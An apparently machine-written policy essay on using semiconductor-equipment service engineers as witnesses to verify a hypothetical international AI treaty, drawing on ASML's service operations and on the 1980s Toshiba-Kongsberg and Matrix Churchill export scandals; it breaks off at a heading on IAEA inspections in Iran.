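# Chip-equipment service engineers as witnesses under an AI treaty

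## What service engineers see inside a chip factory

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The machines inside it, which the industry calls tools, come from a small number of specialised vendors. After the sale, the vendors' service engineers install, maintain, repair and upgrade the tools in the customer's buildings, often in a country far from the vendor's headquarters.

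Such engineers could matter to an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI runs on advanced chips, so the governments that signed it would probably want to know where those chips come from. A state that meant to cheat could build a fab, or set aside part of one, and leave it off the list it gave to inspectors. A foreign company's engineer who had worked there would know that it exists. No AI treaty with a clause on such disclosures exists, so it is unclear whether inspectors could question her, whether they could oblige her or her employer to tell them about the fab, and how the state where the fab stands (the host state) could prevent both.

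The United States and China, the two states whose consent would matter most, have only begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, which experts expected to stop well short of comprehensive governance (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The latest step came on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That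 understanding does not appear in any written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Nothing made public so far covers chip production or inspection, so any account of how a verifier (the international body or foreign government that checks compliance) would use service engineers is a proposal or an inference.

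### Why verifiers would look for fabs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise verifiers to track AI chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cheat would not need a single large building. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. Under their method, verifiers would first establish where the chips are at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then keep them under watch. An undeclared fab would defeat the first step because its chips would never be counted.

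The fab need not be large. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster that could join others in a forbidden training run. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly sixty of the largest AI processors. Even if half of them failed, 5,000 working processors would take fewer than 200 wafers, not counting those needed for memory chips. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a verifier would care about a pilot line in the corner of a declared factory as well as a whole hidden plant.

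Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research before anyone could use them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are largely an exception. Scher and Thiergart judge that these methods are likely to be effective and could verify claims about chip production, among other things, and they point to strong precedent. Vendors' service engineers are one group that such a programme might cover.

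### Tools and the companies that make them

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch vendor's annual report for 2025, describes how a fab builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, tools deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern on the resist with light, bake and develop the resist, etch away excess material with reactive gases, sometimes bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strip off the remaining resist. Other tools measure the result and check for defects. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

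Different vendors dominate different steps. ASML makes lithography scanners, the tools that print the pattern. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strong in deposition and etching, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is strong in coating, developing and etching. KLA, also American, specialises in measurement and inspection. A fab for advanced chips normally buys from all of them, so a state that wanted to hide such a fab would have to account for engineers from several foreign companies. However, foreign engineers would have no reason to enter a fab that the host state equipped only from its own toolmakers.

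Lithography limits what a fab can make. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 or 248 nanometres to print most layers in most chips, while older machines use 365 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, use a far shorter wavelength to print the finest layers of the most advanced chips.

### One scanner, from delivery to resale

ASML publishes descriptions of the work at each stage of a scanner's life, but readers have to infer from the work how long each stage lasts and who else is in the room.

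An advanced DUV scanner needs an export licence before it ships to a customer outside the European Union, so officials in the vendor's home state presumably have its destination on file. Delivery probably takes days and involves hauliers, the customer's building staff and a few people from the vendor.

ASML's job advertisement *Field Service Engineer* (2026) says that its customer support organisation handles "installations, qualification, repair and maintenance" at customers' sites and passes the necessary know-how to the customer. Installing a scanner takes a team, which probably spends weeks on site assembling and aligning it, or perhaps months for an EUV machine. In a new fab, the team works while the rest of the production line is being installed. Engineers from ASML and the customer then carry out qualification, the acceptance test, by running wafers until the machine meets the agreed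 specification.

This early period would be the most useful to a verifier. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after a lithography system is delivered. An engineer who helped install the system would therefore know about the fab long before anyone could find its chips on the market or in a data centre.

Once production starts, the crowd shrinks to a small number of engineers who see the same tools day after day on routine visits. They do not choose when they work. ASML's *Customer support* describes staff who use diagnostics to plan maintenance together with the customer's production schedule, so someone at the vendor learns at least part of that schedule.

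A breakdown again brings in different people. A stopped machine can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute, by ASML's account, so the fab has a strong reason to let in whoever can fix it. The resident engineer tries first. If she fails, a more specialised colleague takes over, by telephone or in person. ASML profiles one of these "second-line" engineers, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines from Chandler, Arizona. According to ASML's *Customer Support*, the company also has more than 1,000 support staff at its headquarters in Veldhoven, some of whom help colleagues in the field. People in other countries can therefore remember a difficult fault in a fab, or have emails about it, though most of them have never been there.

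An upgrade brings a team back to the machine, probably for days or weeks. In 2025 ASML engineers upgraded EUV scanners already installed in customers' fabs to the full NXE:3800E specification of 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model. The engineers who do this work know what the machine could do before and after the upgrade.

A vendor is most likely to lose track of its product in the last stage. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell machines they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these and offers service to the new owners. It intends to keep its PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, working until at least 2035. But a buyer who wanted privacy could presumably hire somebody else to move and restart an old scanner, or use its own engineers. In that case, a service engineer could at most report that a machine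 she came to maintain was gone.

### Residents, visitors and local hires

ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff, by its own count, out of a workforce of more than 44,000. The figure includes service engineers and applications specialists, who help customers get better results from the machines. ASML's undated recruitment page, *Become a customer support engineer*, gives figures of more than 6,000 engineers and more than 4,000 machines in customers' fabs, or about three engineers for every two machines. The two headcounts may differ in date as well as in definition. Either way, a verifier would be dealing with thousands of people, few enough to list by name.

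Service work is also a large source of revenue. ASML's sales from its installed base came to 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of its total sales of 32.7 billion, heise online reports. ASML's results explain that this figure includes "field options", meaning upgrades and add-ons, so service alone brought in less. The same business brought in 5.62 billion in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the latest rise mainly to more machines in the field and heavier use of them. This income depends on customers continuing to let engineers into their factories, so a vendor has a strong reason to dislike any rule that might end that access.

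Some service engineers are residents, who work at the same fab or cluster of fabs all year. Others are visitors, who come for an installation, an upgrade or a difficult fault. Residents would know a fab's normal routine and notice changes, while visitors see less of any one fab but can compare many.

The other is between local hires, who are citizens or residents of the host state, and expatriates. ASML serves each region from local branches, and has 12 customer support sites and a training centre in mainland China. An ASML brochure for recruits mentions technical training in Taiwan and the Netherlands, after which most engineers travel locally and some go farther. This suggests that the resident engineer is usually a local hire and the expatriate is more often a visitor, though it doesn't establish the nationality of the people in a particular fab.

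### What an engineer could testify to

Judging by these tasks, a service engineer's knowledge would divide roughly as follows.

| Matter | Standing of her evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Site and building | First hand | She has been there |
| Model, serial number and configuration of the tool | First hand | She needs them to order parts and follow the right procedure |
| Intensity of use | First hand, for tools she services | Counters, fault logs and the maintenance schedule |
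| Neighbouring tools | First hand, but partial | She sees what stands on her route, unless the fab screens it off |
| Process generation (how fine and advanced the chips are) | Inference | She reasons from the tool's model, its settings and its neighbours |
| Output of the fab | Inference | She knows the pace of some tools and has to guess the rest |
| Chip design | Normally unknown | It sits in the customer's files and on the masks, the plates that carry the pattern |
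| Final buyer | Normally unknown | Sales staff handle it, often in another company |

How far can she get with the process generation? The standard formula for the resolution of a lithography system, which ASML reproduces in its *Strategic report*, gives part of the answer:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure that the system can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus it. The engineer knows the wavelength and aperture from the scanner's model. The factor k₁ depends on optical and process refinements, many of them made by the customer. With an assumed k₁ of 0.3, an EUV scanner (13.5 nanometres, aperture 0.33) prints structures of about 12 nanometres, and the newest type, with an aperture of 0.55, prints structures of about 7 nanometres. The best DUV scanners (193 nanometres,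 aperture 1.35) reach about 43 nanometres.

A fab with only DUV scanners can still make advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, which gives finer patterns than a single exposure allows. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which has no EUV scanners, could make chips of the 7-nanometre class (an industry label, not a measured width). An EUV scanner is strong evidence of advanced production, but it does not show that a fab makes AI processors, since manufacturers of memory chips use EUV too. An advanced DUV scanner fits several explanations, and the engineer would need other clues to choose among them, such as an unusual number of etching and deposition tools nearby.

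A fab's output is even harder to estimate. A scanner that ran without a pause at 220 wafers an hour would make about 158,000 wafer exposures in a 30-day month, but each wafer returns to the scanner once for every layer that needs it. The machine can therefore serve about 16,000 wafers a month if the chip has ten EUV layers, and about 8,000 if it has twenty. The number of layers depends on the customer's process, as does the share of chips that work. An engineer who knew everything about one machine but not the layer count could misjudge the fab's production by a factor of two.

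A service engineer would probably not know that she was in an undeclared fab, because it would seem to her like any other customer's site. Only someone who compared her account with the host state's declaration would notice that the address was missing from it. Her evidence would therefore be most useful as a plain record of which machine, identified by serial number, was in which building on which date.

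### Three channels to a verifier

That information could reach a verifier in three ways, none of which any AI treaty provides for today.

A reporting duty would require the vendor or the engineer to pass on specified facts without being asked. For example, a vendor might have to notify the verifier of every site where its staff install, move or service a scanner. The verifier would not need to suspect anything beforehand. The drawback for the vendor is that it would routinely be informing on its customers, with their knowledge.

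An interview right would let a verifier question a named person or a class of people, such as everyone who serviced tools in a certain province over the past two years. The verifier could ask about details no form anticipates, such as which corridor an engineer was told to avoid or why the spare parts went to a different gate. But the verifier has to know whom to ask, and the engineer has to be willing and free to answer.

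The third channel is machine records, which include the vendor's files on shipments, visits and spare parts, and the operating data that tools generate. ASML's *Financial performance* mentions that its support engineers use AI in the field for machine diagnostics. If a tool is connected, remote diagnostics can send its operating data to the vendor without a visit. Records avoid the risk that an engineer will forget or be intimidated, but a customer can cut a connection or alter a log. Records also need interpretation. A scanner that stops sending data may have been moved, broken down or lost its network link, and a verifier might need an engineer to determine which.

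### Who can reach the engineer

The fab's own staff know far more than any service engineer about the process, the output and often the buyer. But they live under the host state's laws, and their pay comes from the state or a company it can control, so a verifier could hardly count on speaking to them in private.

If the engineer is instead an expatriate employee of a foreign vendor, the vendor's home state can impose duties on the vendor by ordinary legislation. After her visit, a verifier could meet her in her own country or a third one without asking the host state for access. Her expense claims, service reports and messages to headquarters may also be outside the host state's reach. If the host state denies that a fab exists, she might be the only eyewitness a verifier could question without that state's help.

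Much of this advantage disappears when the engineer is a local hire. She may work for a foreign brand, but her contract is probably with a local subsidiary, and her family, home and next job are in the host state. A Dutch or American law binds her employer's parent company more reliably than it protects her. If local hires do most of the routine work, as ASML's regional organisation suggests, the engineers who see a fab for longest and in most detail would be the hardest for a verifier to protect.

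Expatriate engineers pose different difficulties. They have promised their employer confidentiality, and their employer has promised it to the customer. Vendors are also wary of any suggestion that they serve a government. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML denied having offered to act on any government's behalf. A host state that expected visiting engineers to talk could ask the vendor to send local hires instead, or manage without the vendor altogether. Managing without the vendor would be harder, because tools need servicing. American officials have pressed allied governments to stop servicing for Chinese customers because, as Tom's Hardware put it, the machines would become useless over time. How long a state could run an undeclared fab without outside engineers would depend on how quickly that happened.

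## Machine-tool suppliers as informants: Leningrad and Iraq in the 1980s

Two scandals of the 1980s show what a supplier's staff can learn about a closed factory, and what can happen after they report it. In the first, a Japanese trader reported the sale of milling machines that he had helped deliver to a Soviet shipyard. In the second, two men at a British toolmaker told the intelligence services about Iraqi arms factories while their company continued to equip those factories. Both cases involved computer-controlled metal-cutting machines, which Western governments restricted for export because they could make parts for weapons as well as civilian goods.

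None of the three informants was a service engineer. Hitori Kumagai ran the Moscow office of a trading company, and Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson of Matrix Churchill were managers and salesmen. They knew about contracts and prices, which a service engineer in a fab would seldom see, but the engineer would know more about the condition and use of particular machines. The cases are therefore better evidence of how governments treat such informants than of what an engineer could tell a verifier.

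### An order for the Baltic Shipyard

In the autumn of 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find a maker of milling machines for ship propellers. The Norwegian historian Wicken (1988) recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* how Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, found Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for 17 million dollars. Each stood two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers, the computers that steer the cutting, to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. Kongsberg signed its part of the deal, worth about 2 million dollars, in April 1981.

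A propeller blade curves in several directions, so a machine that cuts one has to move along several axes at once. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc, permitted only controllers that steered no more than two axes at once and contained no programmable computer. The Leningrad machines moved along nine axes. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis controller. Toshiba Machine also declared a two-axis machine, for civilian work on Leningrad's power plants.

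Customs officers in Norway and Japan were not equipped to inspect such goods, and in practice relied on the exporters' own checks and papers. An official who compared the Norwegian and Japanese papers would presumably have found that they agreed, because both companies had told the same lie. Only someone who knew the real contract or had seen the machines could have contradicted the papers.

Kongsberg's computer division was losing money and needed orders to survive. The head of the sales department concerned said the company would have lost this order if it had kept to CoCom's rules. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* says that a second Soviet order followed in April 1983, for four five-axis machines at 10.7 million dollars, and that Toshiba Machine disguised them as drilling machines. Toshiba Machine's original contract, for the nine-axis machines, included five years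 of service and spare parts, so the shipyard presumably expected foreigners to keep coming back.

### What Kumagai saw

Kumagai accompanied the installation team and described the visit in a Japanese magazine in September 1987. An American government translation appeared in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Science & Technology Japan* (1987). Two of the nine-axis machines went to a propeller factory across a tram line from the main shipyard. Security there was looser than in the main yard, but the factory manager forbade the visitors to take photographs or enter any area he had not approved. They could not telephone their hotel or the Wako Koeki office, and they needed permission and an escort to leave. They spent their breaks in a comfortable waiting room that had no view of the plant. The lavatory on the factory floor was off limits, so they had to climb back up to the waiting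 room to use one.

The other two machines went to the main yard, close to the slipways, where the Soviets allowed no foreigners. The buyer could withhold a tenth of the price until all four machines ran normally, so Toshiba Machine asked to install these two itself, but the yard refused. Kumagai then noticed that the Soviet workers arrived more exhausted each morning. He concluded that they were spending their nights in the main yard, repeating from memory every step they had watched the Japanese perform.

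This was enough to assemble the machines but not to make them work. Someone also had to write data into the controllers' memory, which nobody could learn by watching, so the yard admitted a specialist from Kongsberg to the forbidden area. Kumagai suspected that the authorities had first won the man's goodwill by quickly approving his marriage to a Soviet woman, but his only evidence was the speed of the approval.

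A host state with an undeclared fab might do much the same. Its staff could learn the routine work by watching and keep foreigners out of the most sensitive rooms until a fault occurred that they could not fix themselves. If so, the best-placed foreign witness would often be a specialist whom the fab reluctantly called in to repair such a fault.

Kumagai had a premonition that the visit would matter and tried to memorise the layout. The magazine printed his sketch plan, which marks the gates, guard towers, floodlights, waiting room, computer room, the positions of the Japanese machines, and one building whose use he did not know.

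In the section for imported equipment, Kumagai also noticed a large propeller-milling machine that a French company had delivered in the late 1970s. He believed it was in use, but a canvas shelter hid the turntable and he never saw it running. He admitted that he could not prove its export had broken CoCom's rules.

The yard's managers gave away some of their plans when they invited Kumagai to lunch and asked about a machine that could cut spiral shafts 20 metres across. At about the same time, Soviet buyers wanted a large centrifuge for testing pilots, which Kumagai took to be for the crews of a new aircraft carrier. He guessed that the shafts were for a silent submarine propulsion system, an idea he got from Tom Clancy's novel *The Hunt for Red October*. Unlike the enquiries themselves, the guess about submarines was not solid evidence.

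His estimates of the yard's output have a similar weakness. He estimated that one machine needed about 20 days to finish a large propeller, including preparation, and that four machines could make at most four a month. But at 20 days per propeller, four machines could have made about six. From the lower number he calculated that the Soviet navy should have had 96 new propellers by 1987. American data showed far fewer quiet submarines, so he doubted that the machines had made the submarines quieter.

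Kumagai was more reliable on dates than on what made the submarines quiet. He had taken part in the deliveries, but he called himself a layman in naval engineering. The first two nine-axis machines started work in December 1983 and cut badly until Toshiba Machine supplied better cutting heads a year later, so they could hardly have made good propellers for submarines that entered service in 1984.

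Wicken concludes that the Toshiba machines probably made propellers for large carriers, and that the submarine propellers probably came from French five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers. If so, the type of machine that Kumagai glimpsed under canvas may have mattered more to the submarine fleet than the machines he had gone to Leningrad to deliver.

### From the letter to the police report

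Kumagai wrote to CoCom's chairman in December 1985, after he had left Wako Koeki. Inquiries went on during 1986. Early in 1987, reportedly at a CoCom meeting, American officials told the Norwegians about Kongsberg's part in the sale. Norwegian officials took the news calmly at first. The American administration pressed Norway and Japan to begin police investigations, more than a year after the letter.

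The letter may not have been the only lead. Some Americans linked the discovery to the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, and others thought investigators had combined information from many sources, but Wicken considers the letter the most likely origin. American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to Japan's prime minister that the Japanese authorities had known of the matter as early as 1985, which fits the date of Kumagai's letter.

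Some of the evidence had disappeared by the time the story came out. Toshiba commissioned a New York law firm to examine its subsidiary's conduct, and Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the firm described burned records and stifled whistle-blowers. Other people inside the business therefore seem to have objected before the scandal broke. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian trade ministry officials had destroyed many important documents about the sales.

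In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported on 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, and judged that 112 of these sales had broken CoCom's rules. Wicken judges most of them less harshly, because some dated from years when the rules were unclear and many others involved three-axis controllers, for which governments usually granted licences on request. By his count, 17 controllers gave Soviet industry something that CoCom would not have accepted.

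Kongsberg also sold controllers to other toolmakers, which helped the police look beyond the Toshiba deal. The police named machine builders in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain as suspects. They also found signs that American companies had broken the rules, and informed the American authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

The sales that the police traced included early five-axis controllers that reached the Baltic Shipyard through the French toolmaker Ratier Forest in the mid-1970s. This roughly matches the French machine that Kumagai saw, though nobody appears to have shown that it was the same one. Tracing components could also work for chip tools. A company that makes an essential component, such as a laser or a vacuum pump, may have records that lead to tools from several vendors, including tools at sites its own staff have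 never visited.

Some Kongsberg employees told the police they had believed that the company held a general permit to export three-axis controllers. It is unclear whether the police also questioned the technicians who had worked in Leningrad, including the specialist whom the yard had let into its forbidden area. Wicken infers that the technicians must have known that the controllers were illegal. Kumagai insisted that they had expected the machines to make propellers for tankers and freighters. Both may be right, since a technician can know how many axes a machine has without knowing what its owner will make with it.

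Foreign witnesses were even harder to reach. Norwegian police asked to interview several Japanese people involved in the affair, but by October 1987 Japan had not complied. The Los Angeles Times reported that every other country concerned except West Germany had ignored Norway's requests for cooperation. These governments were allies and shared an interest in the export rules. The home state, as well as the host state, might similarly obstruct a verifier who wanted to question a vendor's former employees.

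Norwegian law did not treat a breach of CoCom's rules as a crime, so prosecutors could only pursue people for giving the trade ministry false information. In April 1987 this left them with a single suspect at Kongsberg, the head of the sales department, and by October they had three.

The affair became a crisis largely because an office in the Pentagon wanted one. Wicken argues that its staff were fighting an attempt in Congress to loosen export controls, and that the Leningrad case was an ideal example of the harm lax allies could do. The staff publicised the alleged damage to American security. Some people claimed that the new propellers had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth, and that the United States would have to spend 30 billion dollars on new detection equipment. In June 1987 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 1 for sanctions. Kumagai disputed the submarine claim,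 but by then he could not control how others used his information.

### What British intelligence learned from Matrix Churchill

In the British case, the authorities had informants inside the supplier while it was still selling to Iraq. Matrix Churchill, a Coventry toolmaker, had come close to bankruptcy before TMG Engineering, a company secretly controlled by Iraq, bought it in October 1987. According to *Matrix Churchill Group*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the chairman of both companies, Safa al-Habobi, also ran Iraq's procurement effort. Matrix Churchill's managers knew this but told the public that the buyers were European and Middle Eastern investors. The company's turnover rose to about £40 million in 1989, more than £10 million of it from Iraq.

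Matrix Churchill specialised in computer-controlled lathes. A standard lathe can make parts for a tractor or a rocket, so an investigator learns little from its export. But the company also adapted machines to make particular components, and supplied the cutting tools and computer programs for them, so its staff had to know the shape of the component. They knew more about what their machines would make than a scanner engineer does, who can maintain her machine without seeing the design of the chip.

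Gutteridge and Henderson gave British intelligence drawings and information about the Iraqi projects. Gutteridge was the main source. His handler later told a court that he had regarded the company's exports as military. The officer said that the machines could have done other work, but that their software and cutting tools were specific to arms manufacture.

Henderson, the managing director of Matrix Churchill, gave British intelligence a bundle of blueprints in October 1989. In March 1990 he told his contact about "ABA", an Iraqi project to make parts for multiple rocket launchers. *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996), a note on the case by HM Customs & Excise, admits that no one realised the blueprints and the project were connected. British intelligence therefore held the blueprints for months without knowing that they were first-rate evidence.

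Customs also maintained that Henderson had withheld the most important fact from the intelligence service. It said he never disclosed that Matrix Churchill was itself supplying equipment for ABA, or for a second contract, for shell fuses, through the Chilean arms company Cardoen. It also said he had given no hint that the equipment was specifically for military production. The intelligence service told Customs that his work for it was no reason not to prosecute him.

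This version needs some caution because Customs was defending a failed prosecution when it issued its note on 15 February 1996, the day the government published Sir Richard Scott's report on the affair. The note also mentions an intelligence report of 13 October 1989 that related to the exports. Customs investigators saw the report at the time but missed its significance. The authorities destroyed it as a matter of routine in May 1990, and no one remembered it during the prosecution. The report dates from the same month as Henderson's blueprints, although Customs does not name him as its source. At the least, the government had known more about the contracts than its investigators later remembered.

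### Stopping the sales or keeping the source

British officials could have refused the export licences. Matrix Churchill applied for the ABA licence in October 1988, describing the purpose as mechanical engineering and the production of metal components. The government granted that licence, and it approved the Cardoen exports in November 1989.

*Matrix Churchill Group* gives several reasons for these approvals. Officials wanted to protect their intelligence sources and learn more about Iraq's military industries. They feared other European countries would take the orders and British companies would suffer. Some believed the Soviet Union would otherwise have supplied Iraq's arms factories. Others did not worry enough about military uses or did not understand how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got. Incompetence in the licensing offices also contributed. The study does not rank these reasons,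 so it is unclear whether the sales would have stopped without sources to protect.

The argument for protecting them was presumably that a refusal might have shown Iraq that Britain knew the real purpose of the machines. Habobi would then have looked for the leak in a small circle of senior staff. Even if he had not found it, Iraq could have placed its orders elsewhere, leaving the informants with nothing more to report. Granting a licence kept the drawings coming, but it meant that each new piece of intelligence depended on helping the factories that the intelligence was about.

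During 1989 and early 1990, Matrix Churchill's workshops made parts for Iraqi gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The order covered more than 600 components, made to Iraqi drawings. Officials had two informants in the company's senior ranks but failed to appreciate how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was. The ABA machines stayed in Britain only by luck. Their licence ran out in February 1990, before the company had shipped them. The government renewed it in July, but Iraq then invaded Kuwait and came under a United Nations embargo.

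After the war, international inspectors questioned foreign specialists about Iraq's weapons programmes and searched for the machine tools Iraq had imported. By the end of 1992 they had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools and linked 50 of them to the missile programme. They were still looking for another 100, so they apparently had an idea of how many to expect, perhaps from sales records. They also individually assessed 15 of the machines at Iraq's main sites and classed 13 as "key" or "useful" for making centrifuge parts. Few if any of the machines had belonged to the centrifuge programme before the war, so the inspectors were judging what Iraq could do with them in the future.

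TMG also owned a sister company in Ohio, Matrix Churchill Corporation, which had similar but smaller episodes. In April 1988 staff from an American supplier, Bridgeport Brass, visited an Iraqi metal factory, expecting a plant for making shells. In their trip report, they expressed surprise at finding a new, highly modern works that could cast and mill metal in several ways. Recording this required no spying, and an engineer's service report on a fab might preserve an equally useful observation if a verifier could obtain it.

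Another American supplier, Glass Inc. International, was designing a fibreglass plant for Iraq. Its president insisted that the Ohio company obtain an export licence first, because he feared criminal liability for sending certain computers or software without one. Officials in the Commerce and Defense departments recommended refusing the licence. After heavy pressure from the Ohio company and the Iraqi government, the licensing office decided that the equipment didn't need one. The State Department had warned nine countries a few months earlier that Iraq might want such technology for missiles and uranium enrichment. There was no informant to protect in this case, so pressure from the buyer and seller was evidently enough to clear the export.

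### The prosecution of an informant

Customs came to the case separately, through West German authorities, who passed on intelligence in March and May 1990 that Iraq was diverting Matrix Churchill's machines to military use. Just before Customs investigators first visited the company in June, they learned that someone inside it was an intelligence source. They learned that it was Henderson only after arresting him and two fellow directors.

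At a meeting in October 1990, officials at the Department of Trade and Industry raised the problem of protecting sources and worried about exposing ministers to questions. Customs told its lawyer about Henderson's intelligence work and was advised that it had a reasonable prospect of convictions. On 19 February 1991 it charged the three directors with export offences. The prosecutors argued that the directors had obtained licences by claiming a civilian purpose for goods they knew were for making weapons. Customs held that informing for the state gave no one immunity from prosecution.

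The prosecution mainly argued that the machines, cutting tools and computer programs formed a single package, specially designed for military use. If the court rejected this, the prosecutors could still argue that some of the tools and programs were military on their own. An AI treaty might raise a similar problem of proof, since a service engineer could identify a scanner but usually not the chips it helped to make.

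The defendants said the government had known and approved. Their best evidence concerned a meeting in January 1988 at which Alan Clark, then a trade minister, had talked to toolmakers about exports to Iraq. Clark denied encouraging anyone to mislead the licensing office. In July 1991 he signed a statement saying he had been talking about machines for general engineering, and he confirmed it by telephone in September 1992.

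Ministers also tried to keep official papers out of court with public interest immunity certificates, which are formal claims that disclosure would damage the public interest. The judge ordered the release of documents about policy and withheld those about informants. He also withheld intelligence papers at first, but released them in edited form after hearing the nature of Henderson's defence. In total, the defence received 634 more pages. Secrecy would normally have protected Henderson from Iraq, but here it hindered his defence because he needed to show the jury what he had told the state.

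Clark began testifying on 4 November 1992. Under cross-examination the next day, he effectively accepted that the toolmakers might have left the 1988 meeting believing they did not have to state the true use of their machines. This contradicted his written statement. The prosecutors abandoned the case, and on 9 November the judge directed the jury to acquit all three men.

Customs blamed the collapse on a change in one witness's evidence. *Matrix Churchill Group* puts more weight on the defence's success in showing that the government had known the purpose of the exports and encouraged them. It also notes that prosecutors had convincing evidence that the company had lied on its applications. It seems that the company lied to one office while officials elsewhere in government already knew the truth.

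Parliament then demanded the inquiry that Scott led. His report documented illegal British exports to Iraq and the government's failure to stop them even though it knew companies were lying about what the goods were for. Scott also identified 23 further documents that departments had not put forward for possible disclosure at the trial. Customs replied that these were of the same kind as those the defence had received, but conceded that its system for retrieving old intelligence had been deficient and said it had since fixed it.

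### Comparing the informants

Kumagai's motives are in dispute. By his own account, he resigned from Wako Koeki, kept thinking about the shipyard, and considered leaving trade before he wrote to CoCom, unsure whether he was doing the right thing. Wicken writes that the company dismissed him. He then allegedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba paid for his silence, and wrote the letter when Toshiba refused. The machines were in Leningrad whichever version is correct, so a verifier would probably do better to check an informant's facts than to insist on pure motives.

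Henderson had a stronger reason to tell only part of the truth. He and three other directors held 11% of TMG's shares, and Iraqi orders had helped rescue the company. If Customs is right, he informed on his customer while concealing his own company's role. The head of a vendor's sales office might do the same under an AI treaty, describing a rival's deliveries in detail and leaving out her own. A service engineer who owned no shares and negotiated no contracts would have less to hide, although her job would depend on the same customer.

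Kumagai was the better eyewitness and remembered the site well enough to draw a plan of it, but he could not see past the door of the main yard. The Matrix Churchill informants had drawings that showed what the factories were supposed to make. An analyst can study drawings years later without relying on anyone's memory, but British officials failed to connect Henderson's blueprints with the project he described five months afterwards. Service engineers would probably provide evidence more like Kumagai's, which a verifier would have to match with shipping records and satellite images.

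The authorities handled corroboration poorly in both cases. Norway and Japan had accepted consistent paperwork and had no witness to contradict it. After Kumagai came forward, Kongsberg's sales history confirmed the main points of his account and exposed other deals. Britain had witnesses, drawings and a warning from West Germany, but these were spread among offices that did not share what they knew, and no one was responsible for putting the evidence together.

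Kumagai protected himself mainly by leaving before he informed. He wrote from Japan, where the Soviet authorities could not reach him, and after his employer could no longer dismiss him. He later published under his own name. This was long before modern whistleblower laws, and he had nothing more to gain from access to the yard. Henderson was still running his company when he informed. He was in danger if Iraq discovered him, and Britain eventually put him on trial. An engineer who knew of his case would have good reason to ask for a written promise of immunity before talking to anyone. That promise would do little to protect her unless it bound prosecutors and customs officers as well as the verifier.

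The two cases also differed in what happened to the trade. No intelligence service was using Kumagai as a source, so no one had a reason to let sales to the shipyard continue to keep his reports coming. When his information came out, Soviet buyers and their suppliers dropped the deals for the spiral-cutting machine and the pilots' centrifuge. The West could no longer observe the yard, but it also stopped supplying the yard with equipment. In Britain, the sources stayed in place and sales to Iraq continued until the invasion of Kuwait ended them.

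A verifier who relied on a few secret informants among service engineers could face a more acute version of the British dilemma. The engineers' visits would help keep an undeclared fab running. If the verifier challenged the host state about the fab, the state could work out who had visited and exclude them. If the verifier waited for better evidence, production would continue with the vendor's help. A duty to report on every site and every visit might reduce this problem, because a challenge would not point to any particular engineer. The host state would also know in advance that anyone it let in would be reporting.

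## Foreign specialists questioned by nuclear inspectors about Iraq and Iran

Kumagai and the Matrix Churchill managers gave their information to Western governments, which had police, courts and intelligence services to follow it up. An international verifier would probably have none of these. It would be more like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA has twice had to find out what foreign specialists did for a secretive nuclear programme after the specialists had gone home. Its inspectors met at least one of those who had worked in Iran, but for Iraq they seem to have relied mostly on documents, equipment and what governments told them.

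### The explosives expert in Iran

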